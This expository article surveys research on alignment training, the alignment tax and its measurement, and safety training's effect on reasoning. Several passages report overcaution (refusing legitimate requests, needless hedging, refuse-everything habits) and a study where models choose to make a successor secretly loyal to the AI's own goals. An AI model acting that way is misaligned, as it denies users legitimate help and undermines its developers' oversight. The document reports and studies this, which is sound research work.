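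Both accounts could be partly right if fine-tuning strengthens an existing feature mainly on prompts that resemble the training data. On either account, a demonstration's effect depends on what the model has already learned to associate with it, which the SFT loss does not measure.

### Teaching dispositions through text about AI

Some of those associations come from what people have written about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects a model's own behaviour. They trained base models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text, varying only the material about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on a version with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems faced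 high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The scenarios came from two sources, and the artificial documents covered only one of them.

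| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that carried over to scenarios they did not cover, while the effect of those about badly behaved AI was small and did not carry over. All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding such documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well. After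 post-training, the model trained this way chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 13% when the documents were spread throughout base training.

This training took place before SFT, but it used the same objective of predicting the next token. Many of the documents described an AI considering a harmful action, rejecting it and explaining why. Such a text ranks one action above another in words, and a model that learns to apply what it reads can pick up the ranking without a labelled comparison. The loss still only trains the model to match the frequencies in its data, but imitation can also convey a judgement when the demonstrations contain one.

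The test was simple, though. A model's choice between two written options shows how it predicts an AI assistant would behave, and a small model's choice may not match what a capable model would do over a long task. Training was also expensive, so each condition had only one run. It remains unexplained why, after SFT and DPO, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. The documents about well-behaved AI also did not protect models against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning.

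### Values under SFT and DPO

*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the stances that models expressed during SFT and subsequent preference training. SFT moved the models towards the stances in its demonstrations, and these largely persisted. Preference training with DPO and similar methods hardly changed them when it used popular comparison datasets, because the chosen and rejected answers expressed similar values. When it used artificial pairs that differed sharply in values, it could override the stances established by SFT.

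Chen and Shen (2026) compare SFT and DPO more directly in *Value Alignment Tax*. They tried to make Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, value power less, and measured its judgements about actions in everyday scenarios. Over six checkpoints, SFT produced a gain of at most 0.03 on their scale and often moved the model slightly the wrong way. DPO produced a gain of between 0.10 and 0.13 at every checkpoint after the first. Chen and Shen write that SFT had the higher gain, but their own figures contradict this.

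They also measured how strongly judgements about different values moved together, with higher numbers meaning that training one value disturbs others more. The measure ranged from 0.10 to 0.13 under SFT and from 0.12 to 0.16 under DPO. Part of that difference may be because DPO was more successful at changing the model. The comparison covers only one small model and one value, so it cannot establish which method is better for teaching values. But it suggests that demonstrations are a weak way to teach this model values, although *Value Drifts* found that demonstrations had a strong and lasting influence.

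### The version of the claim that survives

Plain SFT on unranked examples does not convey a ranking among them. A ranking has to come from a judge who filters the examples, an assumption about how demonstrators choose, judgements stated in the text, or what the model learned before SFT.

SFT can instil preferences if a preference means a disposition. It can make a model more helpful or more hostile, including on prompts far from its training data. A developer who checks that every example is acceptable still cannot be sure which disposition the model will learn from those examples.

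## What is the alignment tax, and how is it measured?

The alignment tax is the disadvantage of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned alternative, such as longer development, greater use of computing power or worse performance. In papers on language models, the term usually refers only to worse performance, which researchers measure as a drop in test scores after alignment training. The size of the drop, and sometimes whether scores fall or rise, depends on which model they use as the unaligned alternative and how they ask the test questions.

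### How the meaning narrowed

The earliest use of *alignment tax* that Wiktionary records is from a talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had published a 2017 essay called *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (an AGI is an AI with general abilities like a person's). Christiano described the tax as the gap between the most capable AI and one that robustly tries to do what its user wants, or "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

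In this sense, the tax depends on what kind of AI a developer builds as well as how they train it. Christiano gave the example of someone who thinks AI with readable beliefs is easier to align than an opaque neural network. For that person, insisting on alignment means giving up whatever the opaque network does better, so research that improves the readable kind lowers the tax. *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), the published version of the talk, also discusses changing existing algorithms to align them without losing performance. Christiano's alternative to reducing the tax is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them one at a time or helping them coordinate, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

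In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tested whether alignment makes models perform worse, a concern they describe as a tax on performance. Their simplest method of alignment was a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and they ran the same tests with and without it. On two tests of writing Python code, small models did worse with the prompt, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. They warned that stronger alignment methods might still reduce performance.

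Less than two months later, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of InstructGPT, used the term only for a loss in test scores. Training a model only on customers' tasks could make it worse at some academic language tasks. In the discussion section of the full paper, Ouyang and colleagues define the tax more broadly as an additional cost of aligning the model, but they apply the term only to the loss of performance. They discuss the computation needed for training separately, reporting that SFT of the largest model took about 0.1% as much as training GPT-3, and RLHF took about 1.6%.

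Chen and Shen have since extended the term to cover the side effects that training one value has on a model's other values. To compare methods of different strength, they divide the average change in each non-target value by the gain in the target value. If the target value rises by 0.10 and another falls by 0.05, the result is −0.5. A model could have a large tax of this kind without losing any ability.

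### Why developers care about the cost

According to OpenAI's announcement, keeping the tax low matters in practice because developers are less likely to adopt a method that makes models worse at tasks people care about. Ouyang and colleagues add that a high tax gives people an incentive to use more capable but unaligned models.

Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project, develops this argument in the essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which returns to the broader meaning and separates three costs:

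- The performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned baseline.
- The development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who judge answers. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT is 5–20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop.
- The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between finishing the base model and having a version aligned well enough to release. It was about nine months for GPT-3, and had fallen to about three by the time of the essay because OpenAI could reuse data and code.

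The performance tax matters most in a competitive market, where customers can easily switch to a less aligned model that is better at what they need. Leike thinks even a 10% tax could be prohibitive. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The safeguards made some legitimate uses harder, and the rivals became more widely used. Leike acknowledges that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways. A company without competitors would still have reason to avoid the tax, because a weaker model is worth less to its customers.

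Leike argues that a much higher performance tax would be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they are not competing for customers. If the research for each new model needed computing power worth 1% of the model's development cost without a tax, a 1,000% tax would add another 10%, for a total of only 11%. The tax could compound, however, if it rose with each generation of models. Delay would matter more than computing power, because developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment research fell behind AI progress.

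### Measuring the tax in computing power

A five-point drop on a test is hard to convert into money, so Leike proposes measuring how much more computing power the aligned model needs during use to match its performance before alignment. If it needs $T$% more, the tax is $T$%.

One way to use the extra computing power is best-of-$n$ sampling, applied here to answering users rather than picking training examples. If the aligned model always has to generate two answers to match what the unaligned model does with one, it uses twice the computing power, so the tax is 100%.

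Leike's other example is a model that needs the best of four answers on 10% of tasks. The essay gives the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%, but by its own definition the answer is 30%. On the other 90% of tasks the model still writes one answer, so the average number of answers per task is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 4 = 1.3,$$

which is 30% more than one. Multiplying four by 10% counts all four answers as extra, although the unaligned model would have written one of them anyway. Counted that way, the tax in the best-of-2 example would be 200%. In general, if a model needs $n$ answers on a share $f$ of tasks, the tax is $f(n-1)$.

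Losses can rank differently depending on whether they are measured in computing power or test scores. Suppose all questions on a test are equally hard, a model's attempts are independent, and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer. A model whose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70% can make up the loss with two attempts per question, at least one of which is correct 91% of the time, so the tax is 100%. A model that has fallen from 30% to 10% has also lost 20 points, but it needs four attempts, so its tax is 300%. These figures leave out the computing power the checker uses. The tax can't be measured this way if the aligned model never gives a correct answer, for example because it always refuses, since no number of attempts would make up the loss.

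### Score before minus score after

Most papers use a simpler formula. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{before}}) - \Phi(\pi_{\text{after}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is a model's score on a set of general tests. A positive result is a loss, and a negative one is a gain. In their definition, the "before" model is a base model. Their experiments, however, start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training. The experiments therefore measure what further safety training costs an assistant, and leave out anything that the earlier post-training had cost or gained.

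The choice of baseline can change the sign of the tax. Suppose a base model scores 60 on some test, and 66 after SFT. RLHF that rewards only helpfulness would produce a model that scores 76, but the developer also rewards refusing harmful requests, and the finished model scores 70. Its tax is −10 against the base model, −4 against the SFT model and +6 against the helpful-only model. The first comparison measures the effect of all post-training, the second measures the effect of the stages after SFT, and the third measures the effect of also rewarding refusals.

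The prompt also affects the measurement, as Ouyang and colleagues show. SQuADv2 tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage doesn't contain the answer. The score, out of 100, measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the expected answer. The researchers tested the largest models with a plain prompt and with one that also contained worked examples from four other passages.

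| Prompt | GPT-3 (base model) | SFT model | Final InstructGPT | Tax against GPT-3 | Tax against SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.30 | 57.67 | 59.85 | 4.45 | −2.18 |
| With worked examples | 69.75 | 65.90 | 69.93 | −0.18 | −4.03 |

With the plain prompt, InstructGPT has a tax of more than four points relative to GPT-3 and a negative tax relative to the SFT model. Adding worked examples makes the tax relative to GPT-3 slightly negative, but the 0.18-point difference is too small to count as a real gain. The comparison with the SFT model doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the RLHF models started from a different SFT model, which OpenAI trained for fewer passes and with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

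The format has an even larger effect on DROP, a test that requires counting and arithmetic with facts from a passage. The SFT model's tax against GPT-3 is 11.74 points with the plain prompt and −0.58 with worked examples. The examples show the model what a short answer should look like, so part of the tax under the plain prompt may come from the style of the answers. But worked examples don't always help the aligned model. Ouyang and colleagues trained a version of InstructGPT without mixing any of GPT-3's pretraining text into RLHF, and its losses were larger when the prompt contained examples.

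Askell and colleagues had a similar problem with Lambada, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage. Their prompt imposed a small tax at every model size, but formatting changes altered the scores far more.

### Answers that the scoring program misses

Even with a fixed prompt, the score depends on the program that finds the answer in a model's text. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics. The trained versions had learned to put their final answer inside a box command, a piece of mathematical markup. On 500 school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's measured gain from training was 30.6 points when the program read only boxed answers, but 9.8 points when it also read answers stated in ordinary text in the same outputs. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice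 tests, reading both kinds of answer removed 82% of the reported gain. But almost none of the gain disappeared for a larger pair trained with a different recipe.

Lyu studied training for correct answers rather than alignment training, but the effect of either is measured by comparing scores before and after training. If the scoring program misses the base model's answers, the "before" score is too low, and the result may hide a tax or suggest a gain that isn't there. If it misses the trained model's answers, a change of format can look like a loss of ability. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports nearly making the second mistake with a 4-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons. A statistical test for equal performance and scoring that allowed for formatting problems prevented the false conclusion that the model's ability had collapsed. One of three tasks still showed a severe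 loss, another showed a small one, and the third stayed within five points of its original score.

### Can the tax be negative?

The tax on usefulness is often well below zero when an aligned model is compared with its base model. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which is over 100 times as large. Leike describes the performance tax on usability as "quite significantly negative" for most uses, because base models are so hard to direct. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. Those who believe in a negative tax add that the leading companies adopted RLHF largely because they couldn't compete without it. If so, developers don't need to be persuaded to do this kind of alignment.

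Part of this gain follows from the definition of alignment. Askell and colleagues call a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Under this definition, a more helpful model is a more aligned one, and people's preference for it is weak evidence of side effects on other abilities. Tests of abilities that the alignment method does not target are better evidence. For example, Askell and colleagues found coding gains in large models, though these came from a prompt and not from training.

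A deeper objection is that the base model is the wrong alternative. A developer who learns that RLHF makes a model more useful can keep the gains and leave out the restraints, for instance by telling the people who compare answers to reward helpfulness and ignore harm. Let $M$ be all the models a developer could build with a given budget and the known methods, and let $M_A$ be those that are aligned. The tax is then

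$$\max_{m \in M} \Phi(m) \;-\; \max_{m \in M_A} \Phi(m) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The alignment tax cannot be negative, because every aligned model is one of the models the developer could build. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and rationality, reflects this view. Its best case is "No Tax", in which alignment doesn't reduce performance and there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, and its worst case is "Max Tax", in which alignment eliminates all performance.

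In the example with scores of 60, 66, 76 and 70, the tax is −10 when measured from the base model and at least 6 when measured from the best available alternative. Both calculations are correct, but the second is more relevant to a company choosing which assistant to sell, since few customers want a base model.

Defenders of a negative tax reply that some methods might produce safety and ability together, so that removing the restraints would also remove the gains. They suggest that an AI that accounts for other people's interests might be both safer and better at cooperating. With such a method, the most capable model would itself be aligned, so the tax would be zero by the inequality, but developers would have the same commercial reason to choose alignment as if it were negative. The practical question is therefore whether the restraints can be removed without losing the gains. Refusals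 often can be, and Leike notes that the preference for InstructGPT does not account for the drawbacks of content restrictions, which may include refusing legitimate requests.

Even if most alignment methods improved performance, safe AI could still be harder to build than dangerous AI if a powerful system needed just one expensive safeguard that a less careful developer could leave out.

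## Does alignment training weaken reasoning and knowledge?

Alignment training has sometimes caused large drops in scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, and sometimes left scores unchanged or raised them. The best-known drops occurred with InstructGPT in 2022, and the largest recent ones came from training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. A lower score can mean that a model has lost an ability or that it has stopped using it, and few experiments distinguish between the two.

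### InstructGPT's losses

OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into RLHF for the final InstructGPT models because scores on several public tests fell during RLHF without it. Ouyang and colleagues also report results for a version trained without this text, which show the size of the drop. The table compares that version with GPT-3 and the SFT model, all with 175 billion parameters. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short text. All scores are out of 100.

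| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT model | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Plain | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 |
| SQuADv2 | With worked examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 |
| DROP | Plain | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 |
| DROP | With worked examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 |
| French to English | Plain | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 |
| French to English | With worked examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 |
| HellaSwag | Plain | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
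| HellaSwag | With worked examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 |

The RLHF model did worse than GPT-3 in every row. On SQuADv2 it lost 20.6 points with the plain prompt and 17.8 with worked examples, and on DROP it lost 14.5 and 7.5. Neither prompt produces the falls of about 16 points on SQuAD and 17 on DROP that are sometimes quoted. On these four tests the losses were smaller with worked examples than without, although Ouyang and colleagues write that the losses are particularly noticeable with examples.

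SFT alone lowered the score in seven of the eight rows. On HellaSwag with worked examples, it lowered the score by 5.0 points, compared with 3.2 for RLHF. So the tax does not come from preference training alone. These figures can't show how much of the RLHF model's drop came from each stage, because that model started from a different SFT model. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) also reports that SFT lowered the average score on a range of standard tests, while the paper's own method of learning from feedback raised it moderately.

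Although scores fell on some other tests, the RLHF model did better than GPT-3 on RTE, which asks whether a passage implies a given statement. It scored 70.4, compared with 56.3 for GPT-3 with the plain prompt.

### Large models that lost little

In the same year, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reached a more favourable conclusion. It applied RLHF to models of many sizes and tested them on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and language. Small models lost ability on a wide range of tests. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt contained no examples, except on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Their scores stayed level when the prompt included examples.

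Model size can't fully explain the disagreement, since the InstructGPT model that lost 20 points on SQuADv2 was more than three times as large as Anthropic's largest. The choice of tests explains part of it, because Anthropic's seven included neither translation nor the two reading tests on which OpenAI's model did badly. But both teams used HellaSwag, where RLHF lowered the score of OpenAI's model and raised the scores of Anthropic's two large ones. The training also differed, in that Anthropic did not fine-tune on written demonstrations before RLHF and used only a step with much the same effect as a prompt.

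Other early comparisons found little or no average loss. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind, and reports a negligible alignment tax on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and none on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The baseline was the same underlying model with a prompt that made it act as a chatbot, so the comparison excludes any loss caused by the prompt. When OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF on a set of exams, some scores rose, others fell, and the average did not change significantly. The score on one calculus exam fell by nine percentage points, but a single exam has too few questions for that drop to be strong evidence of a loss.

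Alignment training seems to weaken mathematics more than other subjects in some experiments. *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained models to rely on the documents that accompany a question. Reinforcement learning raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's scores on MMLU, TruthfulQA and a test of school science. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, fell noticeably after both reinforcement learning and SFT, though they fell less after reinforcement learning for all three models in the study.

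The paper suggests that mathematical reasoning tolerates few errors. If a model gets each step of a ten-step solution right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it solves about 82% of problems. If its accuracy on each step falls to 96%, it solves about 66%. A drop in accuracy too small to notice on one-step questions can therefore become a drop of about 15 points on ten-step ones.

### Losses that grow with training

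Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured the tax repeatedly during training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open base model, on ShareGPT conversations, then trained it further on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data through ten rounds of best-of-$n$ sampling, using a reward model to select the best responses.

The reward model's average score rose from about 5 to almost 7. Over the same period, the model's reading comprehension score fell from roughly 17 to 11, and its score for translation from French fell from roughly 30 to 5. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose and then fell, but moved by only about one percentage point in all.

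The baseline for this curve is the model after its initial SFT, so the curve leaves out any losses from that stage. Each later round also used SFT, on answers that the reward model had selected, so these losses happened without any training step that made a rejected answer less likely. Lin and colleagues found a similar trade-off with DPO and with reinforcement learning.

Reward and damage both grew as training continued, but the curve does not establish how much damage must come with a given reward. Another method might reach the same reward with less damage, as averaging the model's parameters from before and after training did in the same study. Results from a model with 3 billion parameters are also weak evidence about one a hundred times larger. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. However, a milder version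 of the pattern appeared in InstructGPT. When OpenAI doubled the length of RLHF for its smallest model, with GPT-3's training text mixed in, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

### Teaching reasoning models to refuse

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Training a model to do this can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, so developers may add safety training afterwards. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning ability models lose during this extra stage.

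They started from s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen-32B-Instruct, and fine-tuned copies of it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, going through the data five times. They compared two data sets:

- In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, the chain of thought is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal.
- In SafeChain, the chain of thought is long and different for each request. In one example it considers why someone might want classified information about the FBI, what the law says and how to decline politely.

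They then tested the models on AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (PhD-level science questions) and MATH500 (mathematical problems). A separate model judged how many of 1,000 answers to harmful questions were harmful.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
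| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered the model's average score by 30.9 points, and SafeChain lowered it by 7.1. DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model then did worse on all three tests than it had before learning to reason at length.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of including reasoning in the refusals, because SafeChain also reduced harmful answers less than DirectRefusal did. One way to adjust for this is to divide the loss in accuracy by the fall in harmful answers. The model lost about 0.52 points of accuracy per percentage-point fall in harmful answers with DirectRefusal, and about 0.24 with SafeChain. By this measure, the model still lost less accuracy when the refusals included reasoning, though nobody knows whether SafeChain's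 rate would hold if training continued until harmful answers had almost disappeared.

Two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model gave different results on GPQA:

| Model | GPQA loss, DirectRefusal | GPQA loss, SafeChain | Harmful answers: before, after DirectRefusal, after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 15.2 points | 1.0 point | 50.7%, 6.3%, 42.1% |
| LIMO-32B | 14.6 points | 8.1 points | 29.5%, 1.2%, 30.5% |

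LIMO lost eight points after training on SafeChain and became no safer. DeepSeek's model lost almost nothing. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a larger DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's reasoning, so the text was already close to what the smaller model would write. The length of the reasoning may matter less than this similarity. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better balance of safety and ability.

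The smaller differences here could be chance, but the losses from DirectRefusal are far too large for that. The GPQA scores are based on 198 questions, so a one-point loss is about two questions, and SafeChain's ten-point loss on AIME is three problems out of 30. Researchers often ignore this kind of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

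Huang and colleagues call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their evidence is narrower than that. They used only SFT, on data made up entirely of harmful requests and refusals, and they say the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. In their own table, the model trained with both reasoning data and SafeChain scored more than 15 points higher than Qwen-32B-Instruct. Today's strongest reasoning models have all had extensive post-training, so post-training as a whole doesn't prevent strong reasoning, and the tax comes from particular steps within it.

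### Safety training without a large loss

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the phenomenon that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance", but later experiments give reasons to doubt that the loss is inevitable. SafeChain's developers had already reported that their data could improve reasoning on some tests, though Huang and colleagues failed to reproduce this with a subset of the data.

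*Contrastive Reasoning Alignment* (2026) compared a new safety method with six others on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. The new method did not significantly reduce overall reasoning ability on three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. Several of the methods improved scores on the harder tasks.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, covered a much wider range of sizes, training reasoning models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters to recognise harmful requests. They report greater safety and fewer needless refusals without a loss of general reasoning. They started with SFT on refusals that include reasoning, as SafeChain does. They then used reinforcement learning to reward both safety and correct solutions to mathematical and programming problems, adjusting the updates when the two goals conflicted. A developer can therefore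 make a model safer and keep its reasoning. But the training includes reasoning practice throughout, which may make up for damage from the safety examples, so the result does not show that those examples would be harmless by themselves.

The same paper counts any gain in reasoning as a tax of zero, not as a negative tax. Because real test scores contain random error, this rule can produce an average tax even when training changes nothing. If the error in the measured difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of two points, errors in one direction count as losses and those in the other count as zero, so the average tax is 0.8 points. Averages over many models should therefore count gains as negative taxes.

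*ThinkSafe* (2026) fine-tuned models on safety data that the models had written themselves. For Qwen3-0.6B, this improved safety more than reinforcement learning did, with comparable reasoning. Because both models in that comparison had safety training, it does not by itself show how much reasoning ability, if any, was lost relative to the original model.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. So a model can be both safe and capable of reasoning. This does not rule out an alignment tax, because each of the three might have reasoned better without its safety training. To find out, a developer would have to compare two copies of a model trained identically except for the safety stage.

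When safety training does cause losses, they may be concentrated in harder tasks. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Safety training mainly lowered scores on tests that need several steps of reasoning, such as mathematical problems with diagrams, and scores on simple questions about pictures were largely unaffected. This pattern would be expected if small increases in the error rate at each step compound over a long problem, but long answers also give a model more chances to break off or refuse.

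### Lost or withheld?

Suppose a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions on a test and gets a share $a$ of the others right. Its score is $(1 - r)\,a$. If the score falls from 60% to 48%, the model may now refuse a fifth of the questions and be as accurate as before on the rest, or it may still answer every question but make more mistakes. Researchers have to count refusals separately to distinguish these cases. Even then, if the model refuses mainly the difficult questions, its accuracy on the others will be higher than it would be on the whole test.

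InstructGPT's results on TruthfulQA show that a prompt can make a model give far fewer informative answers without changing its parameters, and so without reducing its knowledge. The test measures how often answers are true and how often they are both true and informative. It counts "I have no comment" as true but not informative. With a prompt of six sample questions and answers, the largest RLHF model gave true answers 75.5% of the time and true, informative ones 75.2% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues then added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. True answers rose to 94.4%, while true, informative ones fell to 58.8%.

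Training can also create a habit of needless hedging. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately, then listed several possible outcomes, including the complete destruction of the pumpkin. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedges because they told their contractors to reward humility about what one knows. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the model hedges this way.

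Rewarding harmlessness can more directly encourage a model to withhold answers. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on comparisons about harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer, so a language model trained on its scores would learn to be unhelpful. Training the reward model on comparisons about both helpfulness and harmlessness largely solved this, especially for large reward models. When the team gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

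*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* reports that Safe-RLHF-V, one of the reinforcement learning methods it tested, made models safer but lowered their helpfulness score on a set of safety prompts to 25%. The paper calls this a severe safety tax. Less helpful models leave users worse off, but the lower score is not evidence that the models became worse at reasoning.

Changing the prompt can reveal abilities that a model has but does not otherwise show. Adding worked examples to the prompt closed the SFT model's gap to GPT-3 on DROP, so SFT had not destroyed the ability to answer these questions. DROP's scoring can give a correct answer a low score because of its style. One question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". The score combines the share of the model's words that appear in the expected answer with the share of the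 expected words that the model gives. "People aged 25 to 44 came second" is correct, but only three of its seven words match, so it scores 60 out of 100.

The RLHF version, by contrast, still trailed GPT-3 by 7.5 points on DROP and 17.8 on SQuADv2 when given worked examples. That makes a real loss more likely but doesn't prove it, because a different prompt might have recovered the missing performance and shown that the model still had the ability. The same doubt applies to the OpenLLaMA curve, since a model that replied to French sentences as if they were part of a conversation would score as badly on translation as one that had forgotten French.

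Bai and colleagues applied RLHF to models already fine-tuned on Python code, using comparisons that contained hardly any programming. They then gave the largest models up to 100 attempts at each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed. The RLHF model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts, even after the team tuned the sampling settings separately for each model. If RLHF had only made the model more consistent while removing some of its solutions, the original should have caught up as the number of attempts grew.

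But the original model did slightly better than the RLHF model when its prompt contained a couple of examples of code. So the gain from RLHF was not a new ability either, because the original model could already write these programs but did not always do so. An alignment tax, whether negative or positive, can reflect a change in how often the model uses an ability that it has both before and after training.

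The evidence is much thinner for the safety training of reasoning models. Huang and colleagues give the example of a request for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. Before safety training, s1.1-32B found the word after a long deliberation. After training on SafeChain, it did not refuse, but concluded that Spanish had no direct equivalent beginning with the same letter. Huang and colleagues suggest that its reasoning had got worse. However, a model that had learned to avoid vulgar answers might also give this response, and the safety-trained model had mentioned a closely related word before reaching its conclusion.

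The much larger losses from DirectRefusal are also ambiguous. Every example in that data set ends the chain of thought after one sentence, and a model that did the same with a mathematical problem would score badly even if it had lost no mathematical knowledge. Short reasoning probably explains only part of the loss, because Qwen-32B-Instruct, which had no training in long reasoning, scored 65.2% on MATH500, while the model trained on DirectRefusal scored only 48.8%. The rest could come from a habit of refusing everything, but not from caution about dangerous subjects, since these are ordinary mathematical problems.

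Huang and colleagues do not report how long the model reasoned on these problems or how often it refused them, though both would be easy to count. A more direct test would be to write the first few lines of an ordinary solution and let the model continue. If its score returned to about 90%, the model had never lost the ability.

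## Does alignment training make models less creative?

Alignment training usually makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. People often prefer those answers but find them less original. Whether the model is less creative depends on whether creativity means variety, originality or quality, which researchers measure separately.

### Variety, originality and quality

Variety belongs to a set of answers. To measure it, researchers draw many answers to one prompt and compare them in pairs. A common method uses a small neural network to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The variety of $K$ answers with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_K$ is one minus their average similarity:

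$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j).$$

A measure of variety of meaning is zero if all the answers mean the same and close to one if they have nothing in common. Other measures count different words and phrases, and the two kinds can give conflicting results. When Karouzos and colleagues had versions of Olmo 3 write stories, variety of meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the finished Think model, while variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

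Originality is a property of a single answer and depends on how far that answer departs from what a reader expects, so researchers usually ask people to judge it. Quality is easy to check when a program can run the code or compare the result with a known answer. For stories and poems, people or another language model judge quality by picking the better of two pieces. A random string of words would score well on variety but very badly on quality.

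### Random numbers and games

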